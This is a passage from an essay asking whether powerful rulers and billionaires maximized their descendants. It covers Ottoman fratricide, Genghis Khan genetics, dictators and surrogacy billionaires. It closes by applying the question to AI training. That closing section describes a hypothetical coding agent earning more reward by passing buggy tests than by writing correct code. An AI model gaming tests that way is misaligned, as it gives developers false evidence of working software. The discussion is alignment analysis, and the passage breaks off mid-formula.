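So the deaths of the nineteen do not show that Mehmed was indifferent to spreading his genes, but his other killings are better evidence of it. He reportedly also killed fifteen slave women who were pregnant by his father. About half of those babies would have been girls, who were no threat to him, and he could have found out which by waiting a few months. Later he executed two of his own sons, Selim in 1597 and Mahmud in 1603. Alderson lists both as rebels, but Ekinci writes that Mahmud had not joined any uprising and had only talked carelessly about what he would do as sultan. When Mehmed died six months after Mahmud, the dynasty consisted of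 two boys, Ahmed and Mustafa.

### The cage

Ahmed I became sultan at thirteen and let his brother Mustafa live. History Today suggests two reasons. The killings of 1595 had disgusted the public, and Ahmed had no sons yet, so if he had killed Mustafa and then died of smallpox, the dynasty would have ended. He went on to have twelve sons and still did not kill Mustafa. According to one traveller at the time, Ahmed had often meant to kill him but fell ill whenever he thought about it.

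When Ahmed died in 1617, his eldest son was thirteen and Mustafa was a grown man, so the council chose Mustafa. From then on the throne usually went to the oldest male in the family. The other princes no longer governed provinces and lived in a closed part of the palace called the *kafes*, or cage. Fratricide became rare, but Ahmed's son Murad IV killed three of his brothers, and Mahmud II killed one in 1808.

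The princes in the cage could have female companions but not children. Ignatius d'Ohsson, an eighteenth-century writer whom Alderson quotes, reported that the women had to take drinks meant to make them infertile. If one gave birth anyway, the midwife left the umbilical cord untied so that the baby would die. Ekinci cautions that no Ottoman source states the ban explicitly, and thinks that some princes may have chosen not to have children. Alderson counts 115 sons of sultans who died childless between 1566 and 1839, either because they died young or because of the rules of the cage. A boy born in 1857 was the first child of a prince in more than 250 years whom the family both acknowledged and allowed to live.

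Confining brothers in the cage was kinder than strangling them, but a sultan's genetic loss was the same, 4.75k for nineteen half-brothers, because the confined brothers could not have children. The cage was also worse for his own sons, who entered it when he died and stayed there childless unless their turn came to rule. A sultan who cared mainly about descendants would have looked for a way to let his sons marry, such as sending them to live under guard far from the capital.

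A brother in the cage did have some value as a spare heir. Murad IV had five sons, but none survived him, and by 1640 his brother Ibrahim was the only male left in the family. Ibrahim had been in the cage since he was two. As sultan, he had eighteen recorded children in less than nine years. He and Murad were full brothers, both sons of Kösem, so these children carried as many copies of Murad's genes as nine of Murad's own would have.

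Murad had tried to prevent this. On his deathbed he ordered Ibrahim's execution, and only their mother's intervention saved Ibrahim. Ibrahim was no threat to a dying man with no sons, and killing him would have ended the dynasty. If the story is true, Murad acted against his own genetic interests and his family's future. Perhaps he thought Ibrahim unfit to rule, or could not bear anyone taking his place.

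### Safety, heirs and daughters

The law of fratricide makes most sense as a way to keep power with one man. It was a poor way to preserve the dynasty, because it repeatedly left the family dependent on a few children who might die of smallpox. The cage solved that problem by keeping other heirs alive in the palace, but having a replacement ready made a sultan much easier to remove. Alderson lists seventeen depositions in the dynasty's history, only three of them before 1617, though lost wars and angry soldiers also account for many of the later ones.

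The Ottomans at first prioritized the sultan's security and later gave more weight to having a spare heir. Neither system was designed to give him many descendants. Fratricide could help a sultan pass on his genes when his brothers were likely to kill him, but the rules of succession created that threat, and the sultans kept their families small even when they were safe.

The sultans' treatment of their daughters is the clearest sign that they did not much care how many descendants they had. A daughter's children did not threaten the succession, so the sultans could have married their daughters to healthy young men and supported as many grandchildren as possible. Instead they gave their daughters to viziers and provincial governors to secure those men's loyalty, sometimes while the girls were still small children. Ibrahim made his daughters' fiancés pay for the girls' upkeep. After about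 six months a husband usually had to return to his province, while his wife stayed in Istanbul.

Alderson found 149 sultans' daughters who married, and they had 115 recorded children between them, fewer than one each. He doubts that midwives always let the daughters' sons die to protect the succession, as was said, because the recorded children of those who married between 1566 and 1876 included 21 boys and 28 girls. Some grandchildren must have gone unrecorded, since the chroniclers took little interest in the female line. Even so, these women had food, servants and doctors, and the sultans could have had many more grandchildren simply by letting their sons-in-law stay at home.

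## Genghis Khan and the Y-chromosome evidence

Most of the family sizes given so far come from court records and travellers' reports, but the famous number for Genghis Khan, who founded the Mongol Empire in 1206 and died in 1227, comes from genetics. In 2003 a team of geneticists proposed that one man in 200 worldwide carries a Y chromosome spread by the khan and his male relatives. Popular accounts, such as Discover's *1 in 200 Men are Direct Descendants of Genghis Khan*, described these men as descendants of the khan himself.

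### How geneticists trace a line of fathers

A man inherits his Y chromosome from his father, and most of it passes down without mixing with any other chromosome. Occasionally it has a new copying error, which all of the man's male-line descendants inherit. Men with many of the same errors therefore share a fairly recent male-line ancestor.

*Y Chromosome of Aisin Gioro, the Imperial House of Qing Dynasty* (Yan, Tachibana and colleagues, 2014) describes two kinds of error in tracing paternal lines. Changes to a single letter of DNA happen rarely, and the widespread ones usually mark branches that are thousands of years old. In short tandem repeats, where the same few letters occur several times in a row, the number of repeats changes more often. These repeats can therefore distinguish families that separated in the last few centuries, but the same change can also happen independently in two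 families.

To date a lineage, geneticists count how many changes separate living men from the type their founder probably had, then divide by the rate at which changes occur. Yan and colleagues cite estimates of that rate ranging from one change per repeat every 10,000 years to one every 36,000. Suppose a team tests 15 repeats and finds that the men are, on average, one change away from the founder. He would have lived about 670 years ago at the fast rate, or about 2,400 years ago at the slow rate, which is more than 1,500 years before Genghis Khan. Wang and Li (2013) warn in *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes* that this uncertainty makes such dates only a rough guide. Geneticists get better dates by reading long stretches of the chromosome and counting the single-letter changes.

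A Y chromosome follows only one line of descent. Ten generations back, a family tree has 1,024 places for ancestors, and a man's Y chromosome came from just one of them. His brothers and his father's brothers carry the same Y chromosome, so it normally can't distinguish him from them.

### The star cluster

Zerjal, Xue and colleagues (2003), in *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols*, tested 2,123 men from across Asia. Most had a Y chromosome that matched nobody else's in the sample. But about 8 per cent, from 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea, had identical or very similar Y chromosomes, which they called the star cluster. If the sample was representative, about 16 million men carried one of these chromosomes, or 0.5 per cent of all men. The cluster was most varied in Mongolia, so it probably began there, and they estimated that its founder lived about 1,000 years ago (range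 700 to 1,300).

Zerjal and colleagues had no DNA from Genghis Khan, so they relied on history to connect him to the star cluster. The cluster's range closely matched the borders of his empire when he died. The only population outside it with the cluster was the Hazaras of Pakistan, many of whom say they descend from him in the male line. A large proportion of the Hazara men had star-cluster chromosomes, which the researchers found in no other group in Pakistan.

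The Hazara evidence is weaker than it looks. Any Mongol soldier who settled in the region could have brought the chromosome, and a family with Mongol ancestors has an obvious reason to claim descent from Genghis Khan. Zerjal and colleagues considered whether many Mongols of the time carried the chromosome, but thought this hard to reconcile with how varied Mongolian Y chromosomes are today.

Even the original study's best estimate put the lineage's founder several generations before Genghis Khan's birth, so the khan's brothers and cousins could have spread it too. In any case, one man's children could not account for most of its growth. Zerjal and colleagues calculated that the lineage's share of the population had to grow by a factor of about 1.36 in each of 34 generations, or about 35,000-fold in total. If a man had forty surviving sons while other men averaged one, the lineage would grow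 as much in that generation as it otherwise would in twelve. His descendants would still have had to increase their share almost 900-fold. They could do this only by keeping their rank and wealth for centuries, and Zerjal and colleagues suggest that the long-lasting dynasty may have mattered as much as the conquests.

### An older founder

In 2018 Lan-Hai Wei and colleagues published a much larger study, reported in Indo-European.eu's *Y chromosome C2 star cluster traces back to ordinary Mongols* (2018). They surveyed 18,210 men from 292 populations and used 34 sequenced Y chromosomes to build a family tree of the cluster and its closest relatives. They estimated that the cluster's founder lived 2,576 years ago, with a range of 1,975 to 3,178 years. Even the most recent date in that range is more than a thousand years before Genghis Khan was born.

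Wei and colleagues concluded that the star cluster was one of the founding male lines of all Mongolic-speaking peoples, and that it spread as those peoples did. They traced it to ordinary Mongol tribes or an ancient clan, and said nobody had yet found direct evidence linking it to Genghis Khan.

The older date also makes the growth less remarkable. A 35,000-fold increase over 2,576 years, or about 86 generations, needs a gain of only 13 per cent per generation. Chance is still an implausible explanation. When Zerjal and colleagues repeated their calculation with a mutation rate ten times lower, which would make the lineage far older, the probability that it had spread by chance was still below one in ten billion. Men in this lineage probably had more surviving sons than their neighbours, but many generations of them were herdsmen who lived before the empire existed.

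Other evidence supports this. Wang and Li report that the cluster is most common among the Kereys, a Kazakh tribe, where 76.5 per cent of men carry it. They think it unlikely that the Kereys got it from the khan. According to *A Dynamic 6,000-Year Genetic History of Eurasia's Eastern Steppe*, 12 of 38 men from Mongol-era graves belonged to the much broader group of lineages that includes the star cluster. Related chromosomes were therefore common among Mongols outside the khan's family, but the figure doesn't show how many of the 12 had the star cluster itself.

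A lineage can also become very common without a famous conqueror. In *Y-chromosome descent clusters and male differential reproductive success*, Balaresque, Poulet and colleagues (2015) searched for similar clusters among 5,321 Asian men and found eleven, covering 38 per cent of the sample. Some began among Bronze Age farming peoples, and most are not linked to any known dynasty. Balaresque and colleagues did not try to name the founders, because that would require ancient DNA or living men with certified pedigrees.

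### The men in the Golden Horde tombs

*Genomes of the Golden Horde elites* (Askapuli, Kanzawa-Kiriyama and colleagues, 2026) examines ancient DNA from three men and a woman of the Mongol elite, who were buried in four grand tombs in Kazakhstan. The descendants of Genghis Khan's eldest son, Jochi, ruled the Golden Horde, the north-western part of the Mongol empire. Local tradition says that one of the tombs is Jochi's.

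The man in that tomb was not Jochi. John Hawks, an anthropologist who worked on the study, explains in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde* that the man lived after 1300, while Jochi died in about 1227. A second man lived in the same period, but the third lived in the 1700s, long after the Golden Horde had ended. All three belonged to one male line, a branch of the star cluster.

The Y-chromosome branch of the men in the tombs is rare today. Live Science's *Far fewer people are related to Genghis Khan than previously assumed* infers that Genghis Khan has far fewer living male-line descendants than the 2003 study implied. This follows only if these men descended from him in the male line, which nobody has shown. They might have belonged to another powerful family that served the dynasty. The paper it reports on is more careful, and presents its results as support for the idea that the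 Mongols as a people left a large genetic legacy.

Without DNA from the khan or a confirmed close relative, the study can't show which branch he carried, or whether he belonged to the star cluster at all. Other lineages are also candidates. Five graves found in 2004 at Tavan Tolgoi in eastern Mongolia contained objects that suggested a link to the imperial family, and *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* reports that the men buried there carried a lineage now common in western Eurasia. However, they may have been related to the khan by marriage. *Y-chromosomal analysis of clan structure of Kalmyks* reports another lineage among the rulers of one Kalmyk group, who may descend from the khan's brother.

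We can reject the figure of one man in 200 without knowing Genghis Khan's branch. If he carried a star-cluster chromosome, so did many other men, and the cluster had by then been splitting into branches for well over a thousand years. Only men on his own branch could be his male-line descendants.

Askapuli told Live Science that a tomb with an inscription naming a descendant of the khan could settle the matter. A single descendant of Jochi might not be enough, because Jochi may not have been the khan's son. Razib Khan's *Genghis Khan, the Golden Horde and an 842-year-old paternity test* recounts that a rival tribe, the Merkits, kidnapped the khan's wife Börte and gave her to one of their men. When the khan's forces freed her about nine months later, she was heavily pregnant with Jochi. A match between descendants of Jochi and descendants of one of his brothers would identify the khan's Y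 chromosome and very probably show that Jochi was his son.

### Giocangga and the Qing nobles

Geneticists have already made such a comparison for the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912. In *Recent Spread of a Y-Chromosomal Lineage in Northern China and Mongolia*, Xue, Zerjal and colleagues (2005) found a second common lineage in 3.3 per cent of 1,003 East Asian men. They estimated that its founder lived about 500 years ago and suggested that he was Giocangga, who died in 1582 and whose grandson Nurhaci founded the dynasty. Even a noble of the ninth rank received about 11 kilograms of silver and 22,000 litres of rice a year, and kept many concubines. But the researchers had no DNA from the family and called their explanation unproven.

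Yan and colleagues tested seven men who said they belonged to the imperial clan, the Aisin Gioro. Two men with complete pedigrees back to Nurhaci, through different sons, had almost identical Y chromosomes. So did a third, whose family tradition traced him to a brother of Giocangga. All three had a rare type that did not match the lineage Xue and colleagues found. Another man with a complete pedigree had an unrelated chromosome, perhaps because of an adoption or an affair. *Genetic trail for the early migrations of Aisin Gioro* (2017) confirmed the clan's lineage by sequencing. The claim about Giocangga is therefore almost certainly wrong.

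The Qing imperial clan's records are better evidence of how many descendants a dynasty can produce. In 1915 the clan had 27,884 living men, all supposedly descended from Nurhaci's great-grandfather, who lived about four centuries earlier. It could have reached that size in 13 or 14 generations if each man had, on average, a little over two surviving sons. Kangxi had 36 recorded sons, but the clan could have grown this large without any man having so many, as long as the state kept paying its members.

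### What the khan had and what he wanted

According to Live Science, Genghis Khan and Börte had four sons and five daughters. He also had children with some of his other wives, but nobody has a reliable total, and nobody can infer one from the star cluster. For comparison, the average Chinese emperor had about fourteen recorded children.

Genghis Khan's family certainly multiplied. The historian David Morgan, quoted in the New York Times' *A Prolific Genghis Khan, It Seems, Helped People the World*, says Jochi had 40 sons. The same article cites the Persian historian Juvaini, who wrote in 1260 that more than 20,000 of the khan's descendants were living in wealth. To reach that number in four generations, each descendant would have needed about twelve children. Princes with many wives could have had that many, but princesses could not, so Juvaini's figure is probably too high.

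Genghis Khan gave lands to all four of his sons by Börte, and their descendants set up courts of their own, which helps to explain this growth. The Ottomans kept one undivided throne, and Mehmed III had nineteen brothers strangled to secure it. Mongol princes also fought each other, but a prince could have a large family without first becoming the only survivor. The difference in the number of descendants may therefore owe more to inheritance rules than to how much either family wanted them.

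Genghis Khan's division of his lands fits either a desire for descendants or a desire for his house to keep ruling. His treatment of Jochi fits the second motive slightly better. If Jochi had an even chance of being his son, their expected relatedness was one-quarter, the same as for a half-brother. Yet the khan reportedly never questioned that Jochi was his, and gave him the largest territory, though also the poorest. Jochi's brother Chagatai did question it, and the khan chose his third son, Ögedei, as heir because Ögedei could keep the peace between the two.

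Discover quotes a saying attributed to Genghis Khan that a man's greatest joy is to defeat his enemies, take their possessions, ride their horses and hold "their wives and daughters in his arms". The saying doesn't mention having children. He may never have said it, and a boast would be weak evidence anyway, but the desires it describes are enough to explain why a conqueror would have many descendants.

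Genghis Khan's conquests are better evidence of what he pursued. Smithsonian magazine's *Are 1 in 200 Men Alive Today Really Related to Genghis Khan?* cites estimates that they killed about 40 million people. If the world had 400 million people then, the deaths raised his family's share of the remaining population by about 11 per cent, which for a man with nine children is the same gain as one more child. Captured land, wealth and women did much more for his line, because they helped his sons support large households. By 1206, though, he was in his mid-forties, ruled Mongolia and could already have supported as many wives and children as he liked, but he spent most of his remaining 21 years at war.

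## Modern dictators and billionaires, with contraception and fertility clinics

Genghis Khan could hardly have had regular sex without fathering children, and sex was the only way he could father them. Twentieth-century technology removed both constraints. Doctors announced the first births from frozen sperm in 1953, the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and the first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978. By the late 1980s a woman could carry a baby that was not genetically hers. Powerful men by then also knew roughly what natural selection favours, which Moulay Ismail did not. They are the closest human case to an agent that understands the objective it was selected for and has new technology to pursue it.

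For the very rich, children are also cheap to produce. According to a letter released by Senator Cotton's office (2026), Chinese clients pay American surrogates more than $50,000 each. If the egg donor, clinic, agency and lawyers bring the total to $200,000 per child, a man with a billion dollars could have a thousand children for a fifth of his fortune. Sperm donation costs a man almost nothing, and a clinic can divide one donation among several women, whereas Moulay Ismail had to sleep with every mother.

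### The longest-ruling dictators

To avoid selecting modern rulers by how many children they had, the table includes every leader from outside a royal family who came to power after 1900, ruled for at least forty years and had left office by 2020. Six men qualify. The table also includes Hitler, Stalin, Mao and the later Kims because of how much power they had, and four monarchs for comparison.

| Ruler | In power | Known biological children | Why included |
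|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel Castro (Cuba) | 1959–2008 | at least 9 | Length of rule |
| Chiang Kai-shek (China, then Taiwan) | 1928–1975 | 1 | Length of rule |
| Kim Il Sung (North Korea) | 1948–1994 | at least 6 | Length of rule |
| Muammar Gaddafi (Libya) | 1969–2011 | 8 | Length of rule |
| Omar Bongo (Gabon) | 1967–2009 | more than 30 | Length of rule |
| Enver Hoxha (Albania) | 1944–1985 | 3 | Length of rule |
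| Adolf Hitler (Germany) | 1933–1945 | 0 | Extent of power |
| Joseph Stalin (Soviet Union) | 1920s–1953 | 3, and probably 2 more outside marriage | Extent of power |
| Mao Zedong (China) | 1949–1976 | about 10 | Extent of power |
| Kim Jong Il (North Korea) | 1994–2011 | at least 5 | Extent of power |
| Kim Jong Un (North Korea) | since 2011 | 1 seen in public, perhaps 3 | Extent of power |
| Ibn Saud (Saudi Arabia) | 1902–1953 | about 100 | Monarch |
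| Sobhuza II (Swaziland) | 1921–1982 | about 210 | Monarch |
| Qaboos (Oman) | 1970–2020 | 0 | Monarch |
| Hassanal Bolkiah (Brunei) | since 1967 | 12 | Monarch |

The six long-ruling dictators had an average of 9.5 children and a median of seven, using the lowest figure for each. Without Bongo, the average falls to 5.4. The Chinese emperors averaged about fourteen without fertility clinics. Bongo also used his family politically. One daughter ran his presidential office, and a son succeeded him.

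Stalin had all his known children by 1926, before he had defeated his rivals. His second wife died in 1932, and he never remarried. When the Germans captured his eldest son, Yakov, in 1941, Stalin reportedly refused to exchange him for a field marshal, and Yakov died in a concentration camp. The refusal is weak evidence of how much Stalin cared about continuing his line, because Yakov already had children and the exchange would have looked terrible to the millions of other families with sons in captivity. It is better evidence that Stalin had no more known children during two decades when he could have had as many as he wanted.

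Mao's last known child was born in 1940, nine years before he took power. His doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in a memoir that Mao slept with a great many young women while he ruled China, and that he had become infertile. If so, the lack of later children is weak evidence of what he wanted, and his treatment of his sons is better evidence. Two sons reached adulthood, and the younger suffered from mental illness. In 1950 Mao let the elder, Mao Anying, go to the Korean War, where an air raid killed him at 28, before he had any children.

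Hitler built his politics on heredity, though his theory of race was false. His government gave medals to German mothers of four or more children, much as Augustus had pressed other people to have large families. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled him saying that people would try to make any son of his the next leader, and that the son would probably lack the ability. Hitler may also have been unable to have children. In 2025 geneticists who analysed blood from the sofa on which he died reported a mutation linked to a disorder of sexual development. But the reason Speer recalled concerned Hitler's position as leader, and it would not have persuaded a man who wanted descendants.

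The Kims handled succession somewhat like the Ottomans. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong Un's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, at an airport in Malaysia, and the American and South Korean governments blamed North Korea. Kim Jong Nam was in his mid-forties and already had several children, so his death did little to limit the spread of the genes he shared with Kim Jong Un, but it removed the most obvious replacement for Kim Jong Un.

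### Four monarchs

Ibn Saud and Sobhuza II are in the table because they are famous for their large families. Ibn Saud took Riyadh in 1902 and spent three decades conquering most of Arabia. He married into many of the tribes he needed as allies. He usually kept to the four wives Islamic law allows at one time, divorcing some to marry others. He had about 45 sons, including the next six kings of Saudi Arabia. Over his 51 years of rule he had about two children a year, slightly fewer than the Chinese emperor Huizong.

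Sobhuza had about 210 children by 70 wives between 1920 and 1970, or roughly four a year. That is only three children per wife, while an ordinary Swazi woman in the 1960s had six or seven. Half as many wives could have borne him as many children, so he must have married some of them for political or customary reasons. Swazi kings marry women from many clans, partly to tie the clans to the throne.

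Qaboos and Hassanal Bolkiah had power comparable to Sobhuza's and far more money. Qaboos overthrew his father in 1970, married a cousin in 1976, divorced her a few years later and never remarried. He had no children, for reasons nobody outside his circle knows, and he left his choice of successor in a sealed letter. He founded a symphony orchestra and built an opera house. Hassanal Bolkiah has had three wives, never more than two at once, and twelve children, though he could easily have afforded a family as large as Sobhuza's. He also has a palace with 1,788 rooms and reportedly several thousand cars.

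### How much secrecy hides

Dictators often hide their families. For decades, Cuban newspapers did not mention the mother of five of Castro's sons. Stalin's secret police made one of his probable sons sign a promise never to reveal who his father was. Outsiders learned of Kim Jong Un's daughter in 2013 from a retired American basketball player who had visited him, and she did not appear in public until 2022. Monarchs have a reason to publicize their children, because a large family is a sign that the throne is secure. This difference in secrecy may explain part of the gap between the numbers of children recorded for dictators and for kings.

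Secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason modern dictators have so few known children. A ruler can hide one mistress and her children, but a hundred children would need nurses, teachers and houses, and many of the children would have come forward after he died, if only for the inheritance. The governments of Hitler, Hoxha and Gaddafi all fell, and no large hidden family came to light. A Frenchman claimed to be Hitler's son, but historians reject this. Anonymous sperm donation would be much easier to conceal, and nobody can rule out that some dictator tried it.

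### Durov

*Forbes* counts more than 3,000 billionaires, and only a handful are known to have dozens of children. Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging app Telegram, is one of them. Fortune (2025) reported that he had six children with three partners, and that a clinic had told him his donated sperm had helped conceive over 100 more in 12 countries. His will leaves all of these children equal shares of his $13.9 billion fortune, which came to about $132 million each.

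Other people gave Durov the idea of donating sperm. According to TheCable, a friend who was struggling with infertility asked him for help, and a clinic then told him that it was short of good donors. Dhanam's *Telegram founder Durov to leave wealth to over 100 children* adds that a doctor called donating his "civic duty". In the 2024 post where he first told the story, Durov wrote that he had stopped donating many years earlier and that a clinic still had his frozen sperm, though news reports usually say that he donated for fifteen years. Lenta.ru's *Сперма внесенного в список террористов миллиардера Дурова осталась доступной для ЭКО* (2026) reports that a Moscow clinic was still offering free IVF with his sperm in July 2026, after Russia had put him on its list of terrorists.

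So Durov has had extremely high reproductive success with very little effort, and seems to have stopped when a bit more effort would have brought him hundreds more children. His will also suggests that he is not trying to have as many descendants as possible. A fitness maximizer would treat donor-conceived children like the others, as Durov did, because all are equally related to him, but Durov's stated reason was that he did not want them to fight after his death. At $200,000 a birth, one child's $132 million inheritance would pay for about 660 more children. Most of his wealth is in Telegram, so he could not spend it all at once, but he could spend some of it.

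### Musk

Elon Musk has had 14 publicly known children, according to Giacomazzo (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted a ‘Legion of Children’ Before ‘Civil War,’ Ex Claims*. That total includes a son who died in infancy and matches the average for an Ottoman sultan. Several of the children were conceived by IVF and a surrogate carried at least one, so he is familiar with the technology.

His public explanation is the falling birth rate. In 2022 he wrote that he was doing his best to help with the "underpopulation crisis", and that a collapsing birth rate was the biggest danger to civilization. Other people's children serve that purpose as well as his own, and he has encouraged other people to have more, whereas a fitness maximizer would prefer them to have fewer.

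Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's 14 children, describes a less public-spirited motive in Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk*. She says he texted her that they needed "a legion of children before the civil war". TVOvermind's *Elon Musk's 14 Children Span Five Mothers*, citing *The Guardian*, quotes a text in which he suggested using surrogates to reach that number before the apocalypse. Musk dismissed the film as a "hit piece", and St. Clair is not a neutral witness. If her account is right, he wants his own children in particular, which worry about population does not explain. But wanting a legion to win, or at least outlast, a conflict is closer to a founder's wish for successors than to a wish for copies of his genes.

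In 2022 Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion. The same sum would have paid for 220,000 births by surrogacy, far more than all the surrogates in the United States could have carried. If he had wanted descendants above all, he would have run out of surrogates long before he ran out of money, and he has not come close to either limit.

### Xu Bo

Xu Bo, the founder of the Chinese video game company Duoyi Network, is the strongest candidate for a modern fitness maximizer, though the number of his children is disputed. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation found at least eight children born or on the way through American surrogates and a request for parental rights to four more, according to *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children* (Burleigh, 2026). The company says only 12 of his children were born in the United States, and IBTimes UK quotes it as putting the total at "only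 a little over 100". His former partner Tang Jing says there may be 300, including 11 she raised herself, according to *Chinese gaming billionaire reportedly fathers 100-plus surrogate children* (Ngo, 2025).

Xu's total may still be rising. *美國代孕母親首發聲 中國富豪逾20孕母懷孕中* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese edition of *The Epoch Times* that relays American reports, says more than twenty surrogates were pregnant for him. CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency to "protect surrogates"* (2026) reports that the head of one surrogacy agency says he did not know Xu was building such a large family. If even an agency did not know how large the family was, outside counts could be much too low.

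Xu has given his reasons more openly than most kings did. He told an American court in 2023 that he hoped about 20 children born in the United States would take over his business. Social media accounts linked to him wrote of wanting "50 high-quality sons", imagined his children marrying Musk's, and claimed that having more children "can solve all problems". He calls himself "China's first father". NDTV's *Chinese Billionaire Has Over 100 Surrogate Children In US* says that he wants boys because he considers them superior and that he hopes to found a family dynasty.

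Succession can't be Xu's whole reason, because no business needs a hundred heirs. Pride in the number may be part of it. The preference for sons is weak evidence of motive here, as it was for kings, because a rich man's son could hire surrogates too. According to the *Journal*, Xu told the judge that he had not yet met some of his children because he had been busy with work. Ordinary fondness for children is therefore a poor explanation, though a fitness maximizer wouldn't need to meet his children as long as someone was looking after them.

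Even so, Xu has spent only a small part of his wealth on producing children. At $200,000 each, a hundred births cost $20 million, less than 2 per cent of his $1.1 billion. Raising them costs more, and the American courts have become an obstacle because the judge refused his request. He may be having children as fast as he can without attracting attention. Of the men in this section, he behaves most like someone who wants as many descendants as possible.

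Other wealthy people are doing something similar on a smaller scale. *The Chinese trend of buying babies abroad* (Marsden, 2026) describes elite Chinese men paying for large numbers of children. But it also cites a survey in which nearly a third of American surrogate births between 2014 and 2020 were for foreign parents, more than 40 per cent of them from China, or about one surrogate birth in eight. Many of the newer clients are women who fear what pregnancy would do to their bodies and careers, which does not suggest that they want enormous families. *Their 21 kids were taken by the state* (CBS News) reports on a couple near Los Angeles who had 21 children, most of them born to surrogates and under three years old. The authorities took the children away after a two-month-old arrived at hospital with injuries that suggested abuse.

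### Do richer men have more children?

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), the demographer Daniel Vining argued that successful people in modern societies have smaller families than unsuccessful people. He presented this as a challenge to sociobiology, because if people use favourable conditions to have more children, the successful should have larger families.

For men, later studies with better records mostly find the opposite. Martin Kolk, a demographer at Stockholm University, used Swedish tax registers to add up what people born between 1940 and 1970 earned over their working lives. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort. Women with higher incomes had fewer children in the earliest cohorts, but this gradually reversed, and in the latest cohorts they had more.

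The advantage is largely a higher chance of becoming a father at all. Chudnovskaya (2019), in *Trends in Childlessness Among Highly Educated Men in Sweden*, found that one in four men with post-secondary degrees had no children by 45, and that those with higher incomes were more likely to be fathers. A more prestigious degree did not make fatherhood more likely. In Japan, *Salaries, degrees, and babies* reports that men with university degrees were more likely to have children in every cohort but the oldest, but they had significantly more children in only one cohort.

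The differences are also small. *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* links the psychological assessments of young Swedish men, born between 1963 and 1979, to their later families. Men with the lowest scores for social maturity had 0.20 fewer children than men who scored 3. Adjusting for income and education reduced the gap to 0.09, about 5 per cent of the average of 1.73 children. Income and education thus seem to account for roughly a tenth of a child in this comparison, and Swedish men who double their income have nowhere near twice as many children.

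Some of the link between income and number of children may also exist because having children changes what people earn. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* found that women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children, but traced much of this to women earning less around the time of a birth. Among white women, those with greater net worth had more children. Fathers might work longer hours to support their families. Even if the whole link existed because income affects how many children men have, the reason could simply be that women prefer to marry men with good incomes.

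Small families did not lead to more descendants in the long run in a 2012 study by Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, which covered about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants over four generations. People from smaller families did better at school and earned more, especially if the family was well off to begin with, but their parents had fewer grandchildren. This counts against one possible defence of the reproductive view, that rich parents have few children on purpose so that each child does well and has more children later.

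Selection may eventually change this. When contraception was poor, wanting sex was enough to produce children. Now people who want children for their own sake are likely to have more of them, and if that desire is partly heritable, it should become more common. But the pill has been on sale for only two or three generations, very little time for such a change.

### Who applies to a sperm bank?

Even a man without power or wealth could have many more children than he does by donating to a sperm bank, since other people would carry, raise and pay for them. Yet most men never ask about donating, and the banks pay donors. If men wanted to spread their genes above all else, they would compete to donate and offer the banks money to choose them.

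An obvious objection is that donating sperm is harder than it looks. Sperm banks accept between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, and customers pass over many of the accepted donors. A donor has to come in regularly for months and abstain from sex before each visit, which makes it harder to find or keep a partner. Many countries limit how many families can use one man's sperm.

These obstacles explain why few men become donors, but not why so few apply. Suppose a bank accepts one applicant in twenty, women choose half of those it accepts, and each chosen donor has twenty children. An application then produces half a child on average, and for most applicants it takes only a few hours and a sperm test. The average Swedish man has 1.73 children in his lifetime. Many men may never have thought of donating, or may dislike the idea of children they will not know, but a fitness maximizer would have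 thought of it and would not care whether he met the children.

The reply doesn't apply to billionaires, who can pay for surrogates or open their own clinics. Even a determined man of ordinary means can get around donor limits. Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician, had at least 550 children through clinics and private arrangements before a court in The Hague banned him from donating in 2023. Dutch guidelines allowed 25 children per donor, so he lied to parents, many of whom he found online, about how many he already had. Millions of other men with healthy sperm could also have offered it online, without lying to anyone, but very few did.

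## Whether the rulers' record says anything about trained AI

Rulers and billionaires mostly used their power for rank, pleasure, safety or conquest, and had far fewer children than they could have had. Whether a powerful AI would similarly neglect the objective it was selected for depends on how much training resembles evolution, and on which part of training we compare with gene copying.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights) learns to predict text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing software, and a scoring system gives each attempt a reward. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

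### Selected for the reward or for the goal?

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but nobody intended this. AI developers do have a goal, such as a model that writes working software, and they design a training reward to measure it, usually imperfectly. What the rulers' conduct implies for AI therefore depends on whether we treat the training reward or the developers' goal as the equivalent of gene copies.

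*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests its code passes with a score from a second model. Some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that wanted only to write correct code would fail those tests, so it would receive less reward than one that wanted to pass every test and get a high score from the second model.

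If the training reward corresponds to gene copies, the rulers' record suggests that a powerful AI would want things that had earned reward in training, rather than devote itself to earning reward. Those things might include correct code, which would suit its developers well. If the developers' intended goal corresponds to gene copies instead, the record suggests that a powerful AI would not do what they wanted.

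The training reward is a closer match to fitness than the intended goal is, because gradient descent responds to scores roughly as natural selection responds to surviving offspring. But people worry about AI mainly because it might not share the intended goal, and the rulers' record is weaker evidence about that. Even if an AI's wants differ from its training reward, as human wants differ from fitness, they might still be close to what its developers intended, because the developers chose the reward to resemble their intentions. Developers also test finished models on measures they kept out of training, and retrain or withhold the models they dislike. To the extent that these tests work, the whole process selects partly for the intended goal.

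Even the training reward is not a single thing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety research group, separates an AI that wants a high reward for the whole episode (the set of actions that share a reward) from one that cares only about the return on its current action. The return on an action at step t is

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

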